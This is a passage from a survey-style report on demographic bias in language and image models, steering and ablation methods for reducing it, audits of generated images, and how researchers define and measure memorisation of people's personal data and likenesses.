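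None of the written explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, the steered model cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring when they examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of bias.

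The jumps of 0.51 and 0.80 probably overstate the effect of writing "Black" in a note. The researchers chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and prison as well as to race, so turning it up may add violence to the patient's story along with a race. The comparison with White patients is also uneven, because no feature in the middle layers responded only to White people (the candidates also responded to "white blood cell") and the researchers had to steer in later layers.

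Steering a model towards a concept and naming the concept in the prompt can have opposite effects. Cyberey and colleagues asked Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, to convict or acquit a defendant based on one utterance. Steering towards "Black" gave a bias score of +20% for convictions, while describing the speaker as Black gave −15%. The three other models showed the same reversal, but smaller. The researchers take this as evidence of bias that ordinary tests miss, which fits the finding by Vedula and colleagues that models behave better when a question names the group. However, Cyberey and colleagues built the steering direction from samples of dialect, which differ in more than the speaker's race. A direction built from other texts gave +5% for the same model, so the sign of the bias score seems more reliable than its size.

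### From invented patients to real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce the bias. They asked the models to invent 500 patients with each of three conditions and counted how many were Black. They repeated the test after adding a one-sentence warning against stereotypes to the prompt, and again after ablating the race feature.

| Condition | Parameters | No change | Prompt | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
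| History of cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 2 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Ablation beat prompting in every case. The original shares are far too high for prevalence to explain. If 14% of the people at risk were Black, gestational hypertension would have to be about 35 times as common among them to produce a share of 0.85, and fibroids about 600 times as common to produce 0.99. Some of the excess may come from the sampling method, which favoured likely words. The study counts a lower share as better, but a share of zero would also be wrong, and the table does not give the true share.

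The realistic tasks used real hospital notes and written cases about pain relief. The researchers made two copies of each, one describing the patient as Black and one as White, and subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", which gives the logarithm of the odds of "Yes". Describing the patient as Black raised these log odds by 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for gestational hypertension and 0.51 for fibroids. A rise of 0.51 would turn a 50% chance of "Yes" into 62%. On pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one disfavoured them by 0.20.

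The researchers ablated every race-related feature they could find, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial gap did not change in three of the five tests. It shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension. Ablating features in five layers instead of one did no better. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but overcorrected for cocaine abuse, where the model became more likely to answer "Yes" for White patients.

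Some of these gaps are less clearly errors than the paper suggests. In the earlier example, where a condition affects 10% of one group and 5% of another, a well-calibrated model asked for a probability should show a gap of about 0.75. The gap for fibroids is smaller, at 0.51. It counts as an error because the researchers wanted evidence from the patient's own history, but their prompt asked whether the patient was "at risk", so the model could arguably consider prevalence. Prevalence can't justify the gap in pain relief, because every patient in those cases should have received medication.

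Ahsan and Wallace suggest that ablation failed on real notes because the models mix race with clinical concepts in those notes. Earlier work on another model also suggests that race is hard to isolate. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that replacing activations in a single middle layer consistently changed a patient's gender in the generated text. Race, however, depended on several tokens and layers, and the researchers could change it only "to a degree".

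Karvonen and Marks had much more success with hiring. They did not use an autoencoder. They took the difference in means between labelled examples, scaled it to get a direction *u* for race and another for gender, and applied this edit for each direction at every token in every layer:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here *v* is the activation and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. If Black candidates average 3 and White candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate's value to 2. Plain ablation would set every value to 0, which is typical of neither group, and it left some models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a percentage point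 in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others.

The contrast fits Peng and colleagues' argument that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. However, the two studies differ in models and tasks as well as methods, so the comparison isn't clean. The hiring edit also prevents a model from using race and gender in any input, which suits deciding whom to interview but could remove useful information from a medical prediction.

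### What else changes when a bias is steered

Anthropic tested steering features to reduce bias a year before Ahsan and Wallace. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes experiments that varied the strength of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet from −20 to 20. Most of the features related to social bias or political views. The model's general knowledge stayed largely intact between −5 and 5, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". When asked to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model without steering offered versions with "he" and with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and defended the choice by saying that most nurses are women, and at 12 it rambled about elementary school teachers.

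Turning that feature up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although its name suggests it would reduce bias. According to Anthropic, this happened because a label describes the text in which a feature is active, not the effect of changing the feature. A feature for neutrality and impartiality did reduce bias in all nine categories of the test, but slightly lowered accuracy. Another, for presenting multiple perspectives, reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy.

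Anthropic compared steering with prompting only on political opinions. Telling the model what to think about abortion moved its share of anti-abortion answers between 13% and 83%, while steering an anti-abortion feature raised the share by 50%. Both methods also changed answers about immigration. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration itself. Anthropic did not find either method clearly better.

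Later studies suggest that such side effects are common. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting bias about race, gender, religion or profession, and then measured all four. Two methods removed a direction from the activations, one edited the parameters and one used a prompt. The test offers a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one, and combines two results:

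score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A model with a coherence of 90 and an *S* of 60 scores 72. If an edit lowers *S* to 55 and coherence to 75, the score drops to 67.5, even though the model has become less stereotyped.

The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments, and scores for other types of bias worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks. Editing the parameters reduced the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% for removing a direction from one layer, but its results varied much more. The researchers blame overlap between concepts inside the models. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) observed such overlap in a small model they trained on 37 novels.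 Links between themes such as gender, family and class became more tangled in the model's deeper layers. The figures for other types of bias are less precise than they look, because religion showed some of the largest effects in both directions and the test had only 78 items about it.

Steering a model against bias can also affect its other behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three models. Improvements in bias stayed below 20%, perhaps because the models already did well, and steering against bias unpredictably changed how often two of the models made things up. Reducing one model's bias on ambiguous questions could make it worse at rejecting openly toxic statements. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, steering against stereotypes works as intended in models that have had only their initial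 training, but in models trained further it mainly suppresses unrelated outputs, which an average bias score can hide.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested steering on six models that tend to continue African American English text in standard English. Steering reduced one measure of this preference by 7% to 21%, compared with 3% to 10% for a light form of retraining, and the models remained largely fluent in standard English. But after steering, they still chose the dialect continuation only 50% to 66% of the time. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that prompting a model to adopt a personality often moved its measured bias around instead of reducing it.

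Developers might avoid some of the damage by choosing features more carefully. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models, measured the side effects, and tried to predict them from properties that take little compute to measure beforehand, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features. The predictions beat simple baselines, and features predicted to have few side effects did cause fewer problems on new text in some respects. But the most useful predictor differed from model to model, and in Gemma 2 the benefit was only partial.

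## Skewed depictions of people in image generators

An image generator's stereotypes are visible in its pictures, whereas a language model's may go unnoticed until the model makes a decision about somebody. Anyone who generates enough pictures can count the people in them. Here, bias in an image generator means a gap between the mix of people it depicts and a chosen reference mix, such as equal numbers of men and women.

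A common measure of this gap is the fairness discrepancy:

FD = √((r₁ − p₁)² + (r₂ − p₂)² + …)

Each *r* is a group's share of the reference mix, and each *p* is its share of the generated images. If a model generates 34% men and 66% women and the reference is 50:50, the discrepancy is √(0.16² + 0.16²) = 0.226. A score of 0 means the two mixes match. When the reference gives every group an equal share, the worst possible score is 0.71 for two groups, 0.82 for three and 0.87 for four, so scores for gender, age and race are not directly comparable.

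The shares come from a separate classifier that estimates the group of each person depicted. The people are invented, so they have no gender or race beyond what the picture suggests, and the score depends on how the classifier labels them.

### Finding and scaling bias features

The 34:66 split is close to the real output of P2, a diffusion model trained on photographs of celebrities. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (a separate work from the survey on superposition), used P2 and Stable Diffusion to test a method called DiffLens. Both models use a U-Net, a network that squeezes an image into a compact representation and then expands it again. DiffLens edits the activation at the narrowest point, the bottleneck. For Stable Diffusion it works like this:

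1. **Learn the features.** The researchers generated 100,000 images of faces, saved the bottleneck activations and trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features on them.
2. **Train a probe.** They generated 1,000 images for each group and trained a probe to predict the group, such as "male", from the activation.
3. **Pick the bias features.** They calculated how much each feature contributes to the probe's prediction, added up the results over 1,000 images and every denoising step, and kept the features with the highest totals (30 in the main experiments).
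4. **Edit them.** DiffLens steers these features by rescaling them or adding to them. It adds only the resulting change to the activation, so details that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct are not lost.

The third step uses an attribution score based on a technique called integrated gradients:

S(sᵢ) = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dα

Here *s* is the list of feature scores for an image, *s*′ is a baseline such as all zeros, and *F* is the probe's probability for "male". As α rises from 0 to 1, the features move from the baseline to their actual scores. The integral is the average sensitivity of the prediction to feature *i* along this path.

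Suppose two features have scores s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the baseline is zero, and the probability of "male" is *F* = 0.5 + 0.1s₁ + 0.05s₁s₂. The probability then rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.8. The average sensitivity is 0.125 for the first feature and 0.05 for the second, so their attribution scores are 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. These add up to 0.30, the full rise in probability. A gradient taken only at the baseline would have given the second feature an attribution score of zero, because that feature affects the probability only when the first is active.

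The attribution score measures a feature's effect on the probe, not on the picture, so the chosen features still need a causal test. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with P2, editing the features chosen by attribution cut the gender discrepancy from 0.226 to 0.002, while editing the features that responded most strongly raised it to 0.303. Applying attribution to raw neurons instead of the autoencoder's features gave 0.072 and noticeably worse images. But an older method that learns a direction at the bottleneck without an autoencoder reached 0.003, so an autoencoder isn't essential for a concept as familiar as gender.

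On Stable Diffusion, the discrepancies from equal shares were:

| Attribute | Unedited | DiffLens | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Age (3 groups) | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.175 |

The gender result is equivalent to moving from a 90:10 split to 53:47. The race result is much weaker, equivalent to one group falling from 73% of the images to 60% while the other three share the rest equally. Two other methods did better on race. A method that learns directions for each group scored 0.175, and further training of the whole model scored 0.198. DiffLens changed the images less than either when editing race, but the researchers warn that a method that barely reduces bias will usually leave the images looking much the same.

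These results come from only four occupations (doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist), with 500 images of each generated from a prompt for a face. They are weak evidence about whole scenes or other jobs.

The edit also leaves the model's stereotyped link between an occupation and a group unchanged. For age and race, DiffLens picks one group at random for each batch of images and amplifies that group's features, by a factor of 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black". The balance comes from this random choice.

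An image generator can depict groups in equal numbers and still stereotype how each group looks. Among the gender features they inspected, the researchers found ones for short hair and moustaches, and one for a sideways pose that also affected age. Turning up such features could increase the number of men by generating more people with moustaches. *Strike a POSE* (2026) studies skew in how four open image generators depict men and women when the prompt states the gender. Its remedy narrowed one gap partly by depicting men at work less often, and it changed the perceived skin tone in about half of the image pairs. A discrepancy score for gender would not detect either change.

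### Why newer image models need a different edit

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. The transformer is a long stack of similar layers with no bottleneck, so there is no obvious place to apply DiffLens. These models also handle the prompt differently. In a U-Net, image regions take in information from the prompt through separate cross-attention layers, which leave the prompt's activations unchanged. In these transformers, word tokens and image-patch tokens pass through the same layers and change each other.

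Sparse autoencoders work on diffusion transformers, but deciding where to edit is a harder problem. *D-Scope* (2026) trains them on several layers and advises developers to test steering separately, because finding more recognisable features does not guarantee better control.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, looked for the layers that contribute most to a person's apparent gender or race by swapping activations between two runs of a model. They took two prompts that differed only in the person's gender or race and generated an image from each, starting from the same noise. They then repeated the first run but, at a single layer, replaced the activations of the image patches with those from the second run. They did this only in the early part of the process, when the main content of the image takes shape. The closer the new image was to the second one, the more that layer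 contributed to the person's apparent gender or race.

The few layers that stood out were 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. For each layer, the researchers learned a direction that made the first run resemble the second. Their method, FairFlow, adds these directions early in the process and then rescales each activation to its original length, which helps preserve image quality.

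FairFlow's results use a different score, which runs from 0 when only one group appears to 1 when all *k* groups have equal shares:

F = 1 − (|p₁ − 1/k| + |p₂ − 1/k| + …) / (2(1 − 1/k))

The researchers tested the edit on 100 occupations that they had not used to find the layers or directions. On FLUX.1-dev, the gender score rose from 0.084 to 0.600 and the race score from 0.164 to 0.489. On Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score rose from 0.113 to 0.597 and the race score from 0.176 to 0.656. For comparison, a 34:66 split scores 0.68. Image quality fell only slightly, and the edit added 0.056 seconds to a run of Stable Diffusion 3.

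The evidence that bias is concentrated in a few layers is weaker than the evidence that FairFlow works. When Chen and colleagues steered random layers of Stable Diffusion 3 instead, the scores still reached 0.430 for gender and 0.506 for race, about two thirds of the full improvement. The swapping experiment also used prompts that name a gender or race, so it shows where the word "female" takes effect. Bias may arise in different layers when a prompt mentions a nurse without specifying a gender.

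Another experiment did use neutral prompts, such as "nurse", in Stable Diffusion 3. Early in generation, the activations for these prompts moved towards those for their stereotyped versions. Steering only the image patches moved them back. The researchers conclude that the emerging picture and the prompt reinforce each other's stereotypes. If so, removing stereotypes from the prompt's activations before generation starts may not be enough in these models.

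### Editing the prompt or the point where it enters

In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited only the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns the prompt into activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations for 257,478 short biographies, each labelled with an occupation and a gender. For each of 28 occupations, they took the difference between the mean feature scores for men and women, and used it to shift the activation of the job title in each new prompt.

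The effect on neutral prompts was small. Across 83 occupations, the more common gender made up an average of 85.18% of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.4 before the edit and 83.49% after it. On SDXL, a larger version, the skew fell by more than six points, but a standard score for image quality also fell, from 13.79 to 10.25. The paper calls the reduction in bias substantial, which seems inconsistent with a change of 1.7 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method worked better when the prompt named a gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the share of images showing the wrong gender from 0.84% to 0.06%. One likely reason for the weak result on neutral prompts is that the network that draws the image has learned the same skew from its training pictures, and editing the text encoder doesn't change that network.

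Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, edit the cross-attention layers, where the prompt meets the image. For each image, their method picks a group at random, with equal chances, and changes the activation *a* at every cross-attention layer:

a′ = (I − UUᵀ)a + αd

The columns of *U* span the directions of all the groups, so the first term removes any gender signal already present in the activation. The second term adds the chosen group's direction *d*, at a strength α typical of prompts naming that group. Without the first term, the old and new signals can mix and produce a person of ambiguous gender.

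The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of eight occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method reduced the average distance from a 50% gender share from 0.403 to 0.051. The share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%, and the share of women among technicians from 0.7% to 37.5%. The method also worked on SANA, a diffusion transformer that keeps separate cross-attention layers, where the average distance fell from 0.473 to 0.097. For race, measured with five groups, the average distance fell from 0.178 to 0.039 on SANA and from 0.172 to 0.042 on SDXL. The classifier did not reliably recognise some racial groups, but the improvements were at least as large when the researchers repeated the measurement with GPT-4o, whose labels they had checked against those of two human annotators.

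The four studies report gender bias in four different ways, but all of their scores convert to the average share of whichever gender appears less often:

| Method | Image model | Occupations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffLens | Stable Diffusion | 4 | 10% | 47% |
| EquiSteer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 10% | 45% |
| FairFlow | FLUX.1-dev | 100 | 4% | 30% |
| FairFlow | Stable Diffusion 3 | 100 | 6% | 30% |
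| Text encoder edit | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 83 | 15% | 17% |

The studies used different prompts and classifiers, so small differences between their scores mean little. The scores also depend on the number of images. FairFlow's test had six images per occupation. If the score is an average over occupations, choosing the gender in each image by a fair coin would leave the less common gender at about 34%, so FairFlow may be closer to its ceiling than it appears in the table. Wu and colleagues generated ten images per occupation, for which a fair coin would give 38%, so sample size doesn't explain their 17%.

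### Auditing the pictures

All of these edits need access to the model's activations, but an audit needs only the generated images, so it can also cover closed commercial systems. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), researchers collected 51,300 images from 27 systems, including products from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Midjourney. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audits gender and skin tone in images from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Image.

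Output audits can also search for concepts that nobody specified. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) runs an object detector over the generated images, then counts how often each concept appears and which concepts appear together. Nearly every image generated from the prompt "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. In another test, about 60% of images of people "jogging" showed a woman, while about 80% of those "running" showed a man.

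These counts depend on the detector. Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated two earlier audits of occupations and found 28% women where the first had reported 31%, but 20% where the second had reported 32%. An audit of outputs also can't show which part of a model causes a pattern.

An audit can also miss a bias when it tests the wrong thing. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) examines SteerViT, a model that doesn't generate images but takes a picture and a phrase and points to the part of the picture that matches. SteerViT recognised people's gender correctly 94% to 99% of the time for every race, which is what a standard accuracy audit would check. But when it was shown four women who differed only in race and asked for "the man", it chose the Black woman 75.6% of the time. An unbiased model would choose each woman 25% of the time.

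The model also pointed at Black people 9.2 percentage points more often when given words about crime than when given words about occupations. Its training captions never include "criminal" or "thief".

Azizi and colleagues then used access to the model's layers to help explain the results. SteerViT adds six cross-attention layers to an existing vision model. When they gave the crime words to only the last two of these layers, and "the person" to the others, they reproduced 93% of the crime effect. Switching off one of the two cut how often the model chose the Black woman from 75.6% to 39.5%, but also made the model worse at finding people and objects generally. Four other models that point at parts of images showed no crime effect, so the fault is in SteerViT's design and training. The same kind of test would suit image generators, since "a thief" doesn't specify a person's race there either.

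### Which mix is the right one?

DiffLens, FairFlow and EquiSteer all aim for equal shares, but an edit towards that goal can move a model further from the real workforce. In US labour statistics, 13% of nurses are men. Men made up 0.7% of the nurses in Stable Diffusion's original images, and EquiSteer raised this to 43.2%, which is nearly equal. Measured against the labour statistics, the discrepancy rose from 0.174 to 0.427.

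For some occupations, it hardly matters whether a model's images are compared with an equal split of men and women or with the actual workforce. According to Gupta and Brown, women make up 48% of US scientists, but between 82% and 99% of the scientists drawn by the Stable Diffusion models they tested were men, which is badly skewed by either standard.

Equal shares are simple and don't reproduce existing inequality, but they depend on which groups are listed. DiffLens counts four races and EquiSteer five, so the target for Black people is 25% in one study and 20% in the other. Latino people have a 20% target in EquiSteer and no category in DiffLens. The targets are even stranger for age, since equal shares of "young", "adult" and "old" would make a third of all depicted firefighters old.

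Workforce shares avoid that absurdity, but somebody has to pick a country and a year, and a prompt rarely names either. Users may also not see the overall mix, even when it is correct. If 13% of generated nurses are men, someone who asks for four pictures will see no men 57% of the time. Human judgments of bias don't provide a clear standard either. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected human ratings of images from five generators and found that the ratings only partly agreed with established measures of bias.

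The purpose of the picture seems a better guide than any single rule. Matching the makeup of the workforce suits an illustration for a report on today's nurses, while showing groups equally is easier to defend for a school poster about careers. Developers usually don't know the purpose, so any default will be wrong for some users. It would help if developers said which default they chose.

If a prompt specifies a group, as "a male nurse" does, every image should show that group. An edit that always picks a gender at random will sometimes get this wrong. When Gaintseva and colleagues tested EquiSteer without any check on the prompt, only about 73% of the images that should have shown a man did so. The full method therefore first checks whether the prompt names a group. At the first denoising step, it measures how strongly the activation points along each group's direction. It leaves the image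 unedited if the result exceeds a threshold set halfway between the averages for neutral prompts and for prompts that name the group. With this check, more than 99% of the images showed the requested gender. But the check makes one decision for the whole image, so if a prompt describes a male nurse next to a doctor, the method cannot keep the nurse male and still vary the doctor's gender.

Historical scenes are harder because the prompt can determine who should appear without naming a group. A request for the signatories of the US Declaration of Independence doesn't mention gender or race, but all the signatories were white men, so neither equal shares nor the makeup of today's workforce is a sensible reference for that picture. In 2024 Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a public backlash, which Chen and colleagues attribute to historically inaccurate and biased depictions.

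A gate could handle such requests only if the activations already represent the implied group strongly enough to pass the threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust the steering strength for prompts that depend on facts, but their experiments cover occupations, complex scenes and unrelated everyday pictures, not history. Developers would need to test any of these edits on historical prompts before using it in a public product.

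## What it means for a model to have memorised a person

A memorised person is a real individual about whom a model has stored identifying text, facts or a likeness from its training data, such as a newsletter editor whose email address a language model can reproduce. Privacy concerns individuals, whereas stereotypes concern groups, so researchers can study stereotypes without naming anyone. Researchers use "memorisation" for at least five different things, one of which doesn't require the model to have stored any information about the person.

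| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact reproduction of text | Given the newsletter's opening lines, a model writes the editor's address as it appeared in training. |
| Partial reproduction of an image | An image generator redraws a training photograph of the editor, but blurred or with a new background. |
| Stored link between a name and a fact | A model names the editor's birthplace, however the user words the question. |
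| Recognisable likeness | An image generator draws the editor in a pose that no training photograph shows. |
| Correct guess from context | A prompt gives the editor's name and employer, and the model builds the address from the company's usual pattern. |

A false statement that a model invents about a real person fits none of these. If a model invents a criminal conviction for the editor, it has not memorised one, because no training document contains it, and there is no stored conviction to delete. A model that repeats a false claim from a training document has memorised an inaccurate document. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models may invent details when a prompt does little to distinguish one person from another, so deleting what a model has stored about the editor could lead it to invent more. How EU data protection law treats such inventions is a separate question.

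### Defining memorisation

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, define three types of memorisation for text. Let *s* be a personal detail, *p* a prompt and *ŝ* the text a model writes in response. The model has memorised *s* if s ⊆ ŝ, meaning that *s* appears somewhere in *ŝ*. The types differ in what the prompt may contain:

- **Verbatim:** *p* is the text that comes immediately before *s* in the training data.
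- **Associative:** *p* is a question built from other information about the person, such as their name.
- **Extractable:** *p* is a generic request, for example for a list of email addresses, and contains nothing about the person.

Other researchers use "extractable" more broadly, for any training text that somebody can get a model to produce.

None of these definitions asks whether the model needed to see the detail in training. A definition by Feldman, which Usynin and colleagues present, does ask this:

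mem(i) = E[M(i) with i in the training data] − E[M(i) without i]

Here *i* is one training example, M(i) is the model's performance on it, and E is the average over many training runs. Suppose a company builds every email address from the employee's name, and a model gives the correct address 90% of the time if it was in the training data and 88% of the time if it was not. The score is only 0.02, because the model is mostly inferring the address from the name. If the address is instead a random string and the figures are 60% and 0%, the score is 0.60, and the model has clearly memorised it. The first address is still more exposed, because the model gives it correctly more often.

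This definition is clear but hard to apply, because estimates based on retraining take hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for a large language model. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining, and researchers have applied them to large language models, but in neural networks their estimates often differ from the effect of actually leaving the example out. The score can also miss memorised information that appears in more than one document. If the editor's address appears in two newsletters, leaving out one changes little, so each newsletter scores close to zero even though the model has memorised the address. To measure whether a model has memorised a person, researchers would have to leave out every document about that person.

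Memorisation should sometimes be judged by person rather than by picture, because a model can memorise a person without necessarily memorising any one photograph. For example, a model can generate a new portrait of a film star that copies no photograph, so a search for copies finds nothing. Removing one photograph of the star from the training data would barely affect the likeness, but removing all of them would presumably affect it substantially.

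A generated chest X-ray can also identify a patient without matching any training image, if it shows that patient's ribs and heart. Nobody would recognise the patient by eye, and the image has no name attached, but somebody with another X-ray of the same patient could connect the two. The generated X-ray therefore counts as a likeness of the patient even though it doesn't show a face.

### Memory or inference from the prompt

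Luo and colleagues tested how much apparent leakage of email addresses and phone numbers is really memory. They used three multilingual models with public training data, so they could check which details the data contained. From this data they collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, keeping only passages with exactly one name. They then measured how much of each detail the prompt already gave away:

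c(s, p) = length of the longest run of characters shared by s and p / length of s

If the target is the phone number 555 0142 and the prompt mentions a fax number, 555 0143, the two share a run of six digits out of seven, so the overlap is 0.86. The researchers adapted the score slightly for each type of detail.

In the verbatim test, they gave each model the 100 tokens before the detail. Results for the largest and smallest models were:

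| Parameters | Detail | Recovered | Overlap when recovered | Overlap when not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Email | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | Email | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Phone | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the recovery rate for email addresses fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits.

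In the associative test, where prompts gave the person's name and sometimes another detail, the models recovered at most 0.06% of email addresses and less than 0.01% of phone numbers. Of the 172 addresses the largest model recovered, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was nearly always a version of the person's name. Given strong clues, the models could also reconstruct details the researchers had taken from outside the training data, which is the most direct evidence of guessing.

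In response to generic requests, the largest model wrote only 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers in about 328 million tokens of output. The email addresses were often public ones beginning with "info" or "service". Eight methods for telling whether a passage containing an email address had been in the training data did little better than chance.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overestimated the privacy risk. This is persuasive for these three models, but a high overlap does not prove that the model guessed, because it may have memorised an address that it could also have worked out. Excluding high-overlap cases therefore gives a lower bound on how much the models memorised.

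The rates also vary greatly between studies. Subramani and colleagues recovered 19.6% of email addresses from a model half the size, though its training data was different and they did not separate recall from guessing. Wei and colleagues invented birthdays that a model could not guess, and found that it supplied such details reliably after enough repetition. So even if models rarely memorise an ordinary address, they may often memorise one that is repeated.

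A correct guess may be as unwelcome to the editor as a memorised address, but it needs a different remedy. Deleting the newsletter from the training data won't stop a model from guessing the address from a company's naming pattern. Guesses can also reveal much more than an address. Staufer cites a 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

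### Copies and likenesses in images

Auditors of image generators have mostly used copy detectors and re-identification models. A copy detector learns to match a picture with edited versions of itself. A re-identification model is trained on several pictures of each person to match different pictures of the same person.

Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), in *LCMem*, built a single network to do both jobs. It works in two stages:

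1. A "teacher" network learns to turn each picture into a list of 512 numbers, so that pictures of the same person get similar lists.
2. A "student" network starts as a copy of the teacher. It learns to give a blurred, rotated or noisy picture the same list that the teacher gives the clean original.

To check a generated picture, the student compares it with every training picture and flags it if the closest match exceeds a threshold.

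The researchers tested the tools on celebrity faces, chest X-rays, chest CT scans and photographs of skin lesions. They set each tool's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of pictures of new people. The table gives the percentage of true matches each tool found.

| Tool | Degraded copy | New picture of the same person | Degraded new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD (copy detector) | 48.7 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
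| Siamese network (re-identification) | 0.4 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| ArcFace (re-identification) | 43.0 | 44.4 | 6.3 |
| LCMem student | 69.6 | 43.3 | 20.6 |

SSCD misses new pictures of a person because it wasn't trained to match different pictures of the same individual. The Siamese network was trained on clean pictures, so it fails when blur or noise hides the details it relies on. ArcFace is a partial exception, since this version found 43% of the degraded copies. But a generated picture may well be both new and degraded. On such pictures, LCMem did far better than its rivals but still missed about four matches in five.

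The Siamese network looks much better on another common measure. Given one pair of pictures of the same person and one pair of different people, it gives the matching pair the higher score 95% of the time. An audit is harder, because it compares each generated picture with the whole training set. The celebrity set has 122,825 training pictures. Even if the chance of a false match were only 1 in 100,000 per comparison, a picture of someone who isn't in that set would have a 71% chance of at least one false match.

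A match therefore does not prove that the generator stored anyone. The tests also used real pictures, so they measure how well LCMem detects matches, not how often generators memorise people. With skin lesions, every tool did little better than chance on patients who were not in its training data, probably because a close-up of a lesion contains little that identifies a patient.

LCMem also works on unfinished pictures, which could let a developer stop a generator before it completes a likeness. In a test on celebrity faces, at least 99.5% of pictures matched their own clean versions by step 20 of 32. Searching the whole training set for a match to an unfinished picture would be harder.

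Medical images need a stricter definition of similarity because healthy brains look much alike. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of real and generated brain scans into three classes. An exact duplicate matches the real scan in every anatomical structure, although it may be blurred. A near-duplicate has the same recognisable anatomy with some local differences, and an unrelated pair has no meaningful match. Three experts labelled 8,780 pairs and agreed almost perfectly.

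The standard measure, SSIM, compares brightness patterns at matching positions in two images. It found 78% of the exact duplicates when the scans lined up exactly, but none after the researchers applied flips, slight rotations and contrast changes. Their own tool, DeepSSIM++, is a network trained to predict the SSIM score that two scans would get if they were aligned. It found 69% of exact duplicates in aligned scans and 58% in altered ones. Its overall F1 score was 85% for aligned scans, compared with 94% for SSIM, and 81% for altered scans, compared with 30% for SSIM.

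These differences make it hard to trust estimates of how often memorisation occurs. Scardace and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Dar and colleagues that identified more than 37% of patient records as memorised and nearly 70% of generated images as copies of patient data. But when Scardace and colleagues retrained that study's detector on their own brain scans, it found under 2% of the exact duplicates. The original figures may be too low, or the detector may have worked poorly on the new scans.

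### Which facts a model links to a name

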